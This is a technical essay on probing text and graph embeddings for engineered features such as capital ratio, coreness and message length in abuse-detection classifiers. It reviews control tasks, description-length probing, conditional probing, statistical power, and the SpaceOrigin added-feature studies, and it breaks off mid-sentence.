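| Word counts (tf-idf) | 22.7 | 97.8 |
| Averaged word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 |
| Network with random weights | 73.3 | 88.8 |
| Trained to translate into French | 80.1 | 58.3 |
| Trained to reproduce the sentence | 99.1 | 17.5 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 71.7 | 87.3 |

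Averaging word vectors, as some moderation systems do, preserves a good deal of information about length even though the average contains no explicit count. This is probably because averages over more words tend to lie closer to the average of the whole vocabulary. Training can also remove surface information. Far fewer words could be recovered from the translation network's embeddings than from those of the same network with random weights, which still received pre-trained word vectors as input. Predictions of length from the translation network's embeddings also became less accurate as training went on.

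*SBERT-WK* (2020) found more surface information in the lower layers of BERT, a widely used language model, than in the upper ones. SBERT, a version trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, consistently scored below BERT on the probing tasks. A moderation system that uses embeddings like SBERT's may have less information about length or exact wording than one built on an ordinary language model.

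Most probes of hate-speech and toxicity models have predicted something other than engineered features. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) trained classifier heads on single layers of BERT-type models to predict the hate label. No layer did best on every dataset and model, but layer 0 consistently did poorly on the Dynabench dataset. *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) measured how much a toxicity model's representations of tweets reveal about the author's self-reported race.

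*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained a classifier together with an adversary, a second model that predicts African American English from the encoded text. The classifier learned to make this prediction harder, and the adversary's accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. After six to eight passes through the data, accuracy on hate speech also dropped sharply. The paper concludes that dialect information cannot be removed entirely without harming the classifier. A new probe fitted to the finished embeddings might recover more dialect information than the adversary did. These results don't show whether a toxicity model's embedding encodes a message's capital ratio or length.

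### Baselines and control tasks

The minimum baseline for any classification probe is always guessing the most frequent class. If 88 percent of messages have a capital ratio below 0.1, a probe that predicts with 88 percent accuracy whether a message is below that threshold may have learned nothing, because always guessing "below" is just as accurate. For a numeric feature, R² already includes the equivalent comparison, since always predicting the mean scores 0.

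A second comparison replaces the embedding with random numbers. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) used 768 random numbers for each item, with the same spread as BERT's real values. These numbers contain no information about the text, so a probe that beats guessing on held-out items suggests a fault in the experiment. A language model with random weights is a harder baseline to beat, because its output still depends on the words. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes recover substantial information from such models, so scores on trained models need to be compared with scores on random ones.

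Raw word counts show how well vocabulary alone predicts a feature. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also fits its probe to tf-idf scores for sequences of three to five characters. For the capital ratio, the counts should come from lower-cased text, so that they capture any link between angry words and capitals but not the capitals themselves. If an embedding predicts the ratio no better than these counts do, the probe may be using vocabulary as a proxy. Conditional probing measures what the embedding adds to such a baseline.

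The fourth comparison is about what the probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

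| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents them. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

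Selectivity can also change a comparison between models. A linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on an untrained version of ELMo's network and 96.6 percent on the trained model's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer therefore probably relied less on recognising individual words, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

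*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, but what the task measures depends on which items keep their label. If an analyst shuffles the labels message by message, nothing memorised in training carries over to the test messages, and even a very powerful probe scores at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels this way, and average accuracy on a two-way task stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. Shuffling is a good check for leaks between training and test data, but it does not measure a probe's capacity to memorise words, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern.

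Belinkov points out that control tasks are harder to design for properties of whole sentences, because sentences seldom repeat. For a word-list feature, the analyst can instead draw random lists of words that are as frequent as the listed insults, count their occurrences in each message, and probe for those counts. If the probe predicts them as accurately as it predicts the number of insults, the embedding preserves information about words in general and doesn't represent insults any better than other words.

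*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. An embedding that identifies each word already supplies half of what the control task requires. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it reached 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

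### Linear and more powerful probes

A linear probe can miss information that is present in a simple form. Suppose one dimension of an embedding is the number of capital letters and another is the number of characters. The capital ratio is the first divided by the second, but no weighted sum of the two equals it. A small neural network could learn to approximate the division.

Supporters of linear probes want to find information that is easy to extract, and worry that a more complex probe will construct features that the original model never uses. Pimentel and colleagues, as summarised by Belinkov, argue instead that every probe underestimates how much information an embedding contains about a feature, so an analyst who wants to measure that amount should use the most powerful probe available. However, *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data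 recovers any property computable from the input. Surface statistics are all computable from the input, so such a probe would recover them unless the model had destroyed the information.

For a moderation classifier, a reasonable probe is about as complex as the classifier head. A linear head can use the capital ratio only as far as a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions approximates it, so a linear probe is the relevant test. If the head is a small neural network, like the one in LionGuard 2, a probe of similar size is fairer. A successful probe shows only that the embedding encodes the feature, since the head may not use it.

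Another answer is to measure how much effort a probe needs as well as its final performance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who has the embeddings and labels and a receiver who has only the embeddings. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. If the probe assigns probability p to the true label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5.

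In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. Suppose the 1,781 labels record whether each message's capital ratio is above the median. The first 181 take 1 bit each. If the next 400 take 0.7 bits each and the last 1,200 take 0.4, the total is 181 + 280 + 480 = 941 bits, compared with 1,781 without a probe. If the probe learns more slowly from another embedding, the later blocks might take 0.95 and 0.7 bits per label, for a total of 1,401 bits. The two probes could still reach the same accuracy when trained on all the data.

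The variational version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe. Its total is KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)], where α is a distribution over the probe's weights, chosen in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits for the probe, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels given the probe.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with both codes. On ELMo's lowest layer, their standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent), but the online code took 302 kilobits to transmit the random tags and only 173 to transmit the real ones. Across ten probe settings on that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from random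 models more clearly. In a second part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained model and 95.7 percent for the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents both codes as the standard methods. But the results depend on the type of probe and on the dataset, so a code length is mainly useful for comparison with others from the same setup.

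### How many messages a comparison needs

With 764 test messages, a probe that is right 80 percent of the time has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. Comparing two probes on the same messages is more precise, because only the messages on which they disagree matter. McNemar's test counts the messages that only the first probe gets right and those that only the second gets right, then divides the square of the difference between the counts by their sum. If the counts are 36 and 24, the statistic is 12²/60, or 2.4. This is below the 5 percent threshold of 3.84, so the difference of 1.6 points in accuracy could easily be chance.

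Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used simulation to estimate how often such comparisons detect a real difference, aiming for 80 percent. A set of 1,024 training and 256 test sentences was enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, because accuracy differed by about 13 points. They needed 16,384 training and 4,096 test sentences to distinguish BERT from averaged word vectors on verb tense, where the gap was about 3 points. On one word-order task, even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to distinguish a logistic probe from a small neural network.

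Zhu and colleagues also give a less reliable formula for the required number of training examples. For probes with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, it uses 2³² × (D + 1) as the number of possible probes. The weights can vary independently, so the correct number is 2 to the power 32 × (D + 1). With that number, the formula guarantees nothing at the paper's sample sizes. The simulations do not depend on the formula.

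### What a failed probe shows

A low score can mean that the embedding lacks the feature, but it can have other causes. Conneau and colleagues found that the network trained to reproduce sentences scored only 17.5 percent on word content. Reproducing a sentence from its embedding requires information about its words, so the embedding presumably contained that information. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it was stored in a complex way that their probe, itself a neural network, could not easily extract.

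Too little data has the same effect. If a weighted sum of 1,024 normally distributed embedding dimensions explains half of the variance in a feature, an unpenalised regression fitted to 1,781 messages would have an average held-out R² of about −0.18. The average would be negative for any feature if the embedding explained less than about 58 percent of its variance. A ridge penalty helps, but how much depends on the data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* uses a power analysis to give a threshold for when a linear probe's failure is informative. A practical alternative is to add an artificial feature of known strength to the embeddings and check whether the probe detects it.

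*Excess Separability* calls a negative result weak evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe tests only for linear information at one place in the model. The evidence is stronger if probes at other layers and a nonlinear probe also fail. *Refit the Probe* reports a case in which a linear probe scored 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer did no better, at 0.525.

A more direct test for capitals is to compare the embedding of Ana's message with that of its lower-case version. If the two differ, the embedding of her message contains some information about the capitals, regardless of the probe's score.

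## Adding engineered features to an embedding in abuse detection

In the added-feature test, an analyst appends one engineered feature to an embedding and checks whether an abuse classifier does better when trained on both than on the embedding alone. If the score barely changes, the analyst concludes that the embedding already "captures" the feature. Noé Cécillon, Vincent Labatut, Richard Dufour and colleagues applied this test to chat from the French online game SpaceOrigin in 2021, and again in 2025 with more embeddings and with text. Unlike a probe, the test depends on the abuse labels, so a feature can count as captured even if nobody could recover it from the embedding.

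### The SpaceOrigin data

Cécillon and colleagues used 2,545 chat messages in the 2025 study. Players had reported 655 of them as abusive, and a moderator had confirmed each report. The researchers drew the other 1,890 at random from messages without a confirmed report. Each message comes with up to 2,000 surrounding messages from the same conversation.

The text methods use only the message. The graph methods use the surrounding conversation, which the researchers turn into a graph using Papegnies and colleagues' sliding-window method. The average graph has 48 people, and the largest has 214. A sentiment analyser also marks each edge as positive or negative, based on what the two people wrote to each other. Graph embeddings that use these signs therefore contain some information about the text.

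For the text, the researchers took five models pre-trained on French and fine-tuned them on their own corpus. Word2vec and fastText give each word one fixed vector, while Flair, CamemBERT and FlauBERT adjust the vector to the words around it. For the graphs, they compared fifteen methods, including two of their own. Some represent only the author of the message, and others represent the whole graph. GraphWave, for example, simulates heat spreading through the graph from the author's vertex. Graph2vec describes a graph by the neighbourhoods of its vertices, much as a document can be described by its words. WDA-SG2V, one of the researchers' methods, extends Graph2vec to use the weight, direction and sign of each edge and some facts about each user.

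The researchers trained an SVM on each representation. They divided the messages into ten parts and ran the experiment ten times, each time training on seven parts and testing on three. Each test set therefore has about 764 messages, about 197 of them abusive. The scores are macro F-measures, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score 42.6.

| Input to the SVM | Numbers per message | F-measure |
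|---|---|---|
| Engineered text features | 29 | 75.21 |
| Word2vec | 300 | 71.14 |
| fastText | 300 | 76.01 |
| Flair | 2,048 | 77.33 |
| FlauBERT, averaged over words | 1,024 | 78.46 |
| CamemBERT, averaged over words | 1,024 | 81.02 |
| Engineered graph features | 477 | 83.40 |
| BoostNE | 136 | 71.53 |
| Spectral Features | 128 | 74.23 |
| GraphWave | 200 | 80.34 |
| WDA-SG2V | 128 | 80.61 |

The best text embedding beat the engineered text features by 5.8 points, but the best graph embedding scored 2.8 points below the engineered graph features. Cécillon and colleagues point out that the graph features were designed for this task and that there are far more of them. The engineered graph features also take nearly four hours to compute, compared with seven minutes for WDA-SG2V.

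Combining text and graphs worked better than using either alone. Joining the CamemBERT embedding to the 477 graph features raised the F-measure to 86.77, and adding the output scores of the two separate SVMs raised it to 87.06. *Addressing Antisocial Behavior in Multi-Party Dialogs Through Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) also found that combined models did best, on a French dataset of simulated bullying.

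Some of the messages on which CamemBERT and WDA-SG2V disagreed suggest why. Only WDA-SG2V detected "dédicace à Yuuki!" ("shoutout to Yuuki!"), a harmless message in itself that its author had posted many times in a row. Only CamemBERT detected "Tu dégages de mon salon" ("Get the hell out of my chat"), which drew no reaction and so left no trace in the graph. Only CamemBERT detected "AUCUN RESPECT WTF?", too, and the researchers attribute this to the capitals. This is plausible, but they did not test it by putting the message in lower case.

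### The rule for "captured"

Earlier work by the group had identified the most useful engineered features, three for text and ten for graphs. Each of these small sets was enough to reach 97 percent of the performance of the full set it came from. In the 2025 study, Cécillon and colleagues appended these features to each embedding one at a time, retrained the SVM and recorded the change in F-measure. They interpreted the change as follows:

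- If the F-measure rises significantly, the embedding does not capture the feature.
- If it rises by more than 0.5 points, but not significantly, the embedding partly captures the feature.
- If it rises by less than 0.5 points or stays the same, the embedding captures the feature.

Under this rule, a feature that produced a statistically significant gain of 0.4 points would count as both captured and not captured. The rule also treats the lack of a significant gain as evidence that the embedding contains the feature, but a real gain can fail to reach significance when the dataset is small.

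### Capitals, TF-IDF and the Naive Bayes score

Under this rule, all the text embeddings captured the capital ratio. All except Word2vec captured the TF-IDF score for the abuse class, and Word2vec captured it partly. None fully captured the third feature, the Naive Bayes score, and Word2vec did not capture it at all.

The detailed results of the 2025 study contradict its summary, which states that the best text embedding "captures all the discriminant text features from the baseline". The results list CamemBERT among the embeddings that did not fully capture the Naive Bayes score. Under the study's rule, adding that score to CamemBERT must have raised the F-measure by at least 0.5 points.

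The Naive Bayes score is an odd feature to test in this way because it is the output of the group's bag-of-words classifier, which is itself trained on the abuse labels. Cécillon, Dufour and Labatut (2021), in *Approche multimodale par plongement de texte et de graphes*, train this classifier after removing punctuation and capitals from the messages. The TF-IDF score also depends on the labels, because it weights each word relative to the abusive class.

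Adding the Naive Bayes score to an embedding therefore combines two abuse detectors. Such combinations often outperform either detector alone because the two make different mistakes. Cécillon and colleagues suggest that the score may be too complex for the embeddings to model. But the score could help even if CamemBERT's embedding contained everything about a message's words, because it adds a second estimate of whether the message is abusive.

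The gain also depends on how the analyst trains the Naive Bayes classifier. If its training data include the test messages, their labels leak into the feature and the measured gain will be too large. If it scores the messages it was trained on, those scores will be more accurate than its scores on new messages, and an SVM trained on them will give the feature too much weight. The usual solution is to score each training message with a copy of the classifier trained without that message.

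### Coreness and the other graph measures

The graph results include the size of each gain, and the table gives the smallest and largest gains across the embeddings for nine of the ten measures. Each average covers everyone in the graph, so the average coreness of Ana's five-person chat is 1.6. Authority is high for people who receive messages from people who write to many other high-authority people.

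| Added measure | Gain in F-measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average coreness, whole period | 0.87 to 7.42 | Partly captured by GraphWave and Spectral Features, not captured by the rest |
| Average coreness, earlier messages | 0.56 to 4.51 | Same as above |
| Average authority | −0.03 to 1.98 | Captured by most, not captured by BoostNE |
| Average closeness | 0.31 to 0.94 | Captured by some, partly by others |
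| Author's closeness, earlier messages | 0.02 to 0.67 | Captured by some, partly by others |
| Reciprocity | 0.02 to 0.88 | Captured by almost all |
| Degree | 0.04 to 0.67 | Captured by almost all |
| Number of people | 0.03 to 0.55 | Captured by almost all |
| PageRank | −0.01 to 0.26 | Captured by all |

The tenth measure, the author's closeness in the graph of later messages, also had mixed results.

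Coreness stands out among the measures, with gains of at least 2 points for both of its versions when added to embeddings that did not capture it. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten measures and a dozen embeddings give about 120 comparisons, so testing at the 5 percent level would produce about three significant gains even if no measure helped. The study found about twenty, nearly all for coreness.

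It is less clear that GraphWave contains more information about coreness than BoostNE does. BoostNE is a weak embedding, with an F-measure of 71.53, and adding average coreness raised it to 78.95. GraphWave started at 80.34 and rose to 81.21. A classifier that makes more mistakes has more room to improve with any useful feature. BoostNE's lower starting score cannot fully explain its larger gain, because WDA-SG2V had the highest score of all the graph embeddings and still did not capture coreness. But GraphWave might contain other information that predicts abuse about as well as coreness does.

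The same problem affects the study's explanation of why some embeddings perform poorly. Cécillon and colleagues suggest that Word2vec scored below the engineered text features because it fails to capture the two most important ones. Their evidence is that Word2vec's F-measure rose when they added those two features. But an embedding that contains little information about abuse will score poorly and improve when combined with useful features, whatever information it lacks.

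### The 2021 study

Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues had already run the test on eight graph embeddings in *Graph embeddings for Abusive Language Detection* (2021). They used the same 655 abusive messages but only an equal number of non-abusive ones. (They give the total as 1,320, although twice 655 is 1,310.) Their 459 engineered graph features reached an F-measure of 88.08. This score is not comparable with the 83.40 in the 2025 study, because half of the messages in the 2021 data are abusive and only about a quarter in the later data are.

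They also added each whole embedding to the full set of engineered features. The last column shows the change from 88.08.

| Embedding | Alone | With 459 features | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node2vec | 83.70 | 89.03 | +0.95 |
| GraphWave | 83.04 | 87.97 | −0.11 |
| Graph2vec | 81.91 | 89.16 | +1.08 |
| Spectral Features | 79.88 | 88.34 | +0.26 |
| Walklets | 79.49 | 88.15 | +0.07 |
| DeepWalk | 78.85 | 87.73 | −0.35 |
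| FGSD | 77.06 | 87.27 | −0.81 |
| BoostNE | 63.28 | 86.54 | −1.54 |

Graph2vec helped most, so it probably contains information relevant to abuse that the 459 features lack. Yet it had done badly on the added-feature test, failing to capture average coreness, strength (the total weight of a person's edges) and the hub score (high for people who write to those with high authority). How well an embedding does on the chosen measures is therefore a poor guide to how much useful information it contains.

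In 2021, all or almost all of the embeddings counted as capturing PageRank, closeness, reciprocity and the number of people. The 2025 results were similar, although closeness was captured less well. Average coreness was difficult to capture in both studies, but Node2vec partly captured it in 2021 and did not capture it in 2025. This change may not reflect a difference in what Node2vec represents, because the researchers also changed the sample, the class balance and how they built the graphs.

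One result from 2021 is hard to reconcile with the word "captured". The nine best graph features, used without any embedding, reached an F-measure of about 85.4, or 97 percent of the full set's performance. GraphWave captured all nine at least partly, but scored only 83.04. If an SVM could extract all nine from the GraphWave embedding, it should have been able to do about as well as an SVM that received them directly.

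The threshold may account for this. A feature that adds 0.4 points counts as captured, but nine such features could together add 3.6 points. Features may also help only in combination, which a test that adds them one at a time will miss. Adding all nine at once would have been a useful check. Similarly, the 2025 study combines CamemBERT with the graph features but does not report results for CamemBERT with all 29 text features.

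### Conditional probing

The added-feature test closely resembles a method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for a different question. They wanted to know what a representation contributes to predicting a property beyond what a simpler baseline already provides. The usual approach is to train one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtract:

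Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Here X is the text, φ(X) is its representation, B is the baseline, and Perf is a probe's performance at predicting the property. The difference Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B) can be misleading. Suppose the property is part of speech, B identifies each word, and φ(X) gives the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so the probe on φ(X) does worse than the one on B and the difference is negative, even though φ(X) contains exactly the information that B lacks.

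Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; **0**])

The brackets mean the two lists of numbers are joined, and **0** is a list of zeros that keeps the inputs the same length. The choice between the usual subtraction and conditional probing can change a finding. In ELMo, the two upper layers differed by 0.04 bits of information about parts of speech when measured by subtraction (0.20 against 0.16), but by only 0.02 bits when measured by conditional probing (0.22 against 0.20).

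The SpaceOrigin test has the same form, but with the roles rearranged:

| Role | Hewitt and colleagues | SpaceOrigin test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, given to both models | Word vectors from the input layer | The embedding |
| Added input | A deeper layer of the language model | One engineered feature |
| What the models predict | A linguistic property | Whether the message is abusive |

If *e* is the embedding, *z* is the feature and the SVM predicts the abuse label, the gain is

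Perf([*e*; *z*]) − Perf([*e*; 0])

This estimates how much adding the feature to the embedding helps the SVM predict the label. A probe would instead predict *z* from *e*, without using the abuse label.

Hewitt and colleagues also give a formal definition of the quantity they estimate. They choose a family V of allowed models, such as all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty about Y, given an input R, as the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve:

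H_V(Y | R) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log *f*[R](Y)]

The conditional information is then the amount by which the extra input reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

This quantity cannot be negative, because the definition requires that some model in the family can ignore the extra input. Measured performance can still fall, as it did in 2021 when adding BoostNE to the engineered features lowered the F-measure by 1.54 points. Such losses mean that the SVM, with limited data, did worse with the longer input, not that the input contained less information.

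The F-measure is also coarser than the measure in the definition. If a feature raises an abusive message's estimated probability of being abusive from 0.6 to 0.9, it adds information, but the F-measure does not change because a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message either way.

### Three cases in which the test misleads

Suppose the analyst tosses a coin for each message and appends the result to the embedding as 0 or 1. The coin has nothing to do with abuse, so the F-measure should barely change, and the rule classes the coin flip as captured by the embedding. But the language model produced the embedding before the toss, so no probe could predict the result from the embedding better than chance. Hewitt and colleagues prove more generally that an input independent of both the label and the baseline adds no conditional information.

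Adding the number of people in the graph to a graph embedding raised the score by at most 0.55 points, even when the embedding represented only the author's vertex. A single vertex's embedding may already encode the size of the conversation, or size may provide little information about abuse once the classifier has the rest of the embedding.

**A feature can be absent but redundant.** Take again a language model that converts all text to lower case. Suppose its embedding still shows whether the wording is hostile, and that 1,000 messages divide as follows:

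| Wording | Capitals | Messages | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Yes | 180 | 144 |
| Hostile | No | 120 | 96 |
| Not hostile | Yes | 70 | 7 |
| Not hostile | No | 630 | 63 |

Capitals predict abuse on their own but add nothing once the classifier has the wording. Of the 250 messages in capitals, 151 (60 percent) are abusive, compared with 21 percent of the others. But with or without capitals, 80 percent of hostile messages and 10 percent of non-hostile messages are abusive. The test therefore classes capitals as captured by the embedding, even though the embedding never received them.

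Suppose that the moderators become stricter about shouting and mark all 250 messages in capitals as abusive. Adding the capitals feature would then improve the classifier a great deal, so by the same test the feature would count as not captured by the embedding, even though only the labels have changed.

This may explain the SpaceOrigin result that every text embedding, including the weakest, captured capitals. Comparing a probe for the ratio with lower-cased word counts would help test this explanation.

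**An embedding can contain a feature in a form that the SVM cannot extract.** Suppose one dimension of an embedding is +1 if a message contains an insult and −1 if it contains a compliment, and another is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. "You are an idiot" and "you are not a genius" are abusive, while "you are a genius" and "you are not an idiot" are fine. The product of the two dimensions is +1 for the abusive messages and −1 for the others. If the four kinds of message are equally common, a linear SVM can classify at most three of them correctly using the two dimensions alone. Adding the product as a feature lets it classify all four correctly, so the product counts as not captured under the test, even though the two dimensions determine it exactly.

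A curved boundary could separate these four groups if the embedding had only two dimensions. Finding one in 1,024 dimensions with 1,781 training messages is much harder. Hewitt and colleagues give the more extreme example of encryption, where an encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information about the topic, but a simple classifier can use only the decrypted one.

Coreness may be a case of this kind. It is computed by repeated pruning, and an SVM may not be able to reconstruct it from an embedding that describes the graph in another way. The large gains show that average coreness gave the SVM useful information in a form that the embeddings did not provide, though the embeddings may still have contained that information.

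In the 2025 study, some gains came from inputs that added no new measurements of the message. To combine text and graphs, the researchers first joined the two representations, then also added the scores of the two SVMs trained on them separately. Although those scores are computed from the same representations, adding them raised the F-measure in all five combinations, by 0.12 to 0.46 points.

### Half a point on 764 messages

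A threshold of 0.5 points is small for a dataset of this size. A classifier that missed 46 of the 197 abusive messages in a test set of 764 and wrongly flagged 69 others would have a macro F-measure of 81.0, about the same as CamemBERT's. Catching three more abusive messages would raise its score by 0.58 points, so three messages can make the difference between "captured" and "partly captured".

Retraining the SVM with any extra input will change some of its decisions. Suppose a useless feature changes whether the classifier is right on 30 of the 764 messages, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The net number of corrections has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 messages, which is nearly one point of F-measure. In a single run, a useless feature would quite often appear partly captured by the embedding, and a useful one could appear captured.

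Averaging ten runs reduces this noise, but by less than it would with ten separate datasets, because all ten runs use the same 2,545 messages and any two training sets share many of them. Cécillon and colleagues do not name their significance test in the 2025 study. In their French paper from 2021, they used Student's *t*-test at the 5 percent level. The ordinary form of this test assumes independent results.

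This assumption can change the outcome. Suppose a feature raises the F-measure by 1 point on average over ten runs, and the gains have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ordinary paired test gives *t* = 1/(1.2 × √(1/10)) = 2.64, which is above the threshold of 2.26, so the feature counts as not captured under the rule. A common correction for overlapping runs adds the ratio of test to training data under the square root, which gives *t* = 1/(1.2 × √(1/10 + 3/7)) = 1.15. The feature then counts as partly captured.

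In the 2025 graph results, the largest gain that counted as partly captured was 1.81 points, for coreness with Spectral Features. The smallest gain that counted as not captured was 1.98 points, for authority with BoostNE. A study with more messages could detect smaller gains, so more features would probably count as not captured even if the embeddings were identical. The researchers report that more data improves all of their methods to a similar degree. This supports their ranking of the methods, but the three categories still depend on sample size.

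### One extra dimension among 1,024

A useful feature may also fail to raise the score because the SVM gives it too little weight. How much weight it gets depends on the SVM's kernel, the formula that measures how similar two messages are, and on the scale of the feature. The 2025 study names the SVM program, SVC from the scikit-learn library, but specifies neither the kernel nor any scaling of the inputs. Cécillon, in *Abuse detection in online conversations with text and graph embeddings*, the description of the study's public code, lists version 0.24.2 of the library. Unless the user chooses otherwise, SVC in that version uses the radial basis function kernel:

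K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The default γ is 1 divided by the product of the number of dimensions and the variance of all the input values. Suppose the researchers used these defaults, and each of an embedding's 1,024 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the analyst appends one feature scaled the same way, γ is 1/1,025. Two messages with the same embedding that differ on the new feature by four standard deviations, a very large gap, would still have a similarity of exp(−16/1,025), or about 0.98. Two typical messages would have a similarity of about 0.14. The SVM would therefore treat the first pair as nearly identical, even if the new feature were the only thing that distinguished abuse from ordinary chat.

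Small differences in similarity can still add up over many training messages, so an SVM may make some use of the feature. But the test is probably less sensitive for long embeddings. Most of the graph embeddings have 128 dimensions, so one added measure affects the distance between two items about eight times as much as it would with CamemBERT. Word2vec, the only text embedding that failed to capture the Naive Bayes score, has 300 dimensions, which may have contributed to its result. However, fastText also has 300 and partly captured the score.

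Without scaling, an engineered feature can have too little or too much influence on the distance between examples. Ana's message has a capital ratio of 0.83, and a more typical message might have a ratio of 0.04. The squared difference is 0.62, while two typical embeddings with unit variance in each dimension have a squared distance of about 2,048. The number of people in a SpaceOrigin graph, by contrast, has a standard deviation of about 20. Appended unscaled to a graph embedding with 128 unit-variance dimensions, it would add about 827 to the average squared distance, compared with 256 from the whole embedding. The SVM would then compare conversations mainly by the number of people in them.

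Scale could therefore explain part of the difference between the graph measures. Average coreness can be well above 1 in a dense graph of 48 people, whereas reciprocity and PageRank never exceed 1. If the researchers did not scale the inputs, coreness had a better chance of affecting the SVM. Large values alone do not produce a gain, though, since the number of people is also large and added almost nothing. More seriously, a useful measure with a small range could appear to be already captured by the embedding because the SVM hardly responded to it.

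Two control features would make the results easier to interpret. The first is the real feature with its values shuffled among the messages. Appending it to the embedding, and repeating this with many different shuffles, shows how large a gain can arise by chance with this SVM and this scaling. The second is an artificial feature that agrees with the abuse label in, say, 90 percent of messages. If appending it barely raises the F-measure, the SVM is not sensitive enough for a small gain from the real feature to be informative.

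A probe is needed to establish whether an embedding encodes coreness, because neither control would show this. Cécillon has published the SpaceOrigin graphs and the learned embeddings, so other researchers could compute the average coreness of each graph and try to predict it from each embedding. They could not probe for the capital ratio, because the game's chat messages are not public.

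## Testing whether a classifier uses an encoded feature

To find out whether a classifier head uses a feature that a probe has recovered, an analyst has to change the feature, in either the embedding or the message, and measure how the classifier's output changes. Either change can also disturb other features, and most disputes about these tests concern how to limit these side effects.

### Features that a model encodes without needing them

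In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode features that their task does not require. The task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a model choose the answer. They did the same with singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and singular objects (43,178 pairs), and trained comparison models on equal numbers of ordinary pairs. A probe with one hidden layer then predicted tense or number from each model's embeddings of new sentences.

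Each cell of the table gives the probe's accuracy, first on the model trained on ordinary pairs and then on the model for which the feature never varied. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Encoder | Starting word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pre-trained | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent network, average | Pre-trained | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
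| Recurrent network, maximum | Pre-trained | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent network, last state | Pre-trained | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |
| Sum of word vectors | Random | 61.3 / 61.4 | 67.3 / 67.0 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
| Recurrent network, average | Random | 63.8 / 63.1 | 68.5 / 69.1 | 63.9 / 63.8 |
| Recurrent network, maximum | Random | 61.1 / 61.5 | 70.3 / 70.6 | 64.7 / 64.3 |
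| Recurrent network, last state | Random | 63.9 / 62.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 | 63.9 / 62.0 |

Making a feature useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Replacing the pre-trained word vectors with random ones lowered it far more. Much of what the probe found therefore came from the vectors' pre-training. The same may be true of moderation classifiers that start from a pre-trained language model.

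The experiment has a gap. Keeping tense constant removes any reward for using it, but also any penalty, so a model could still respond to tense in an arbitrary way when it meets a sentence in the present. Ravichander and colleagues' synthetic task comes closer to closing the gap. Its "sentences" are strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second string follows from the first if both begin with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a *c* after the first letter of some strings, in one of four ways:

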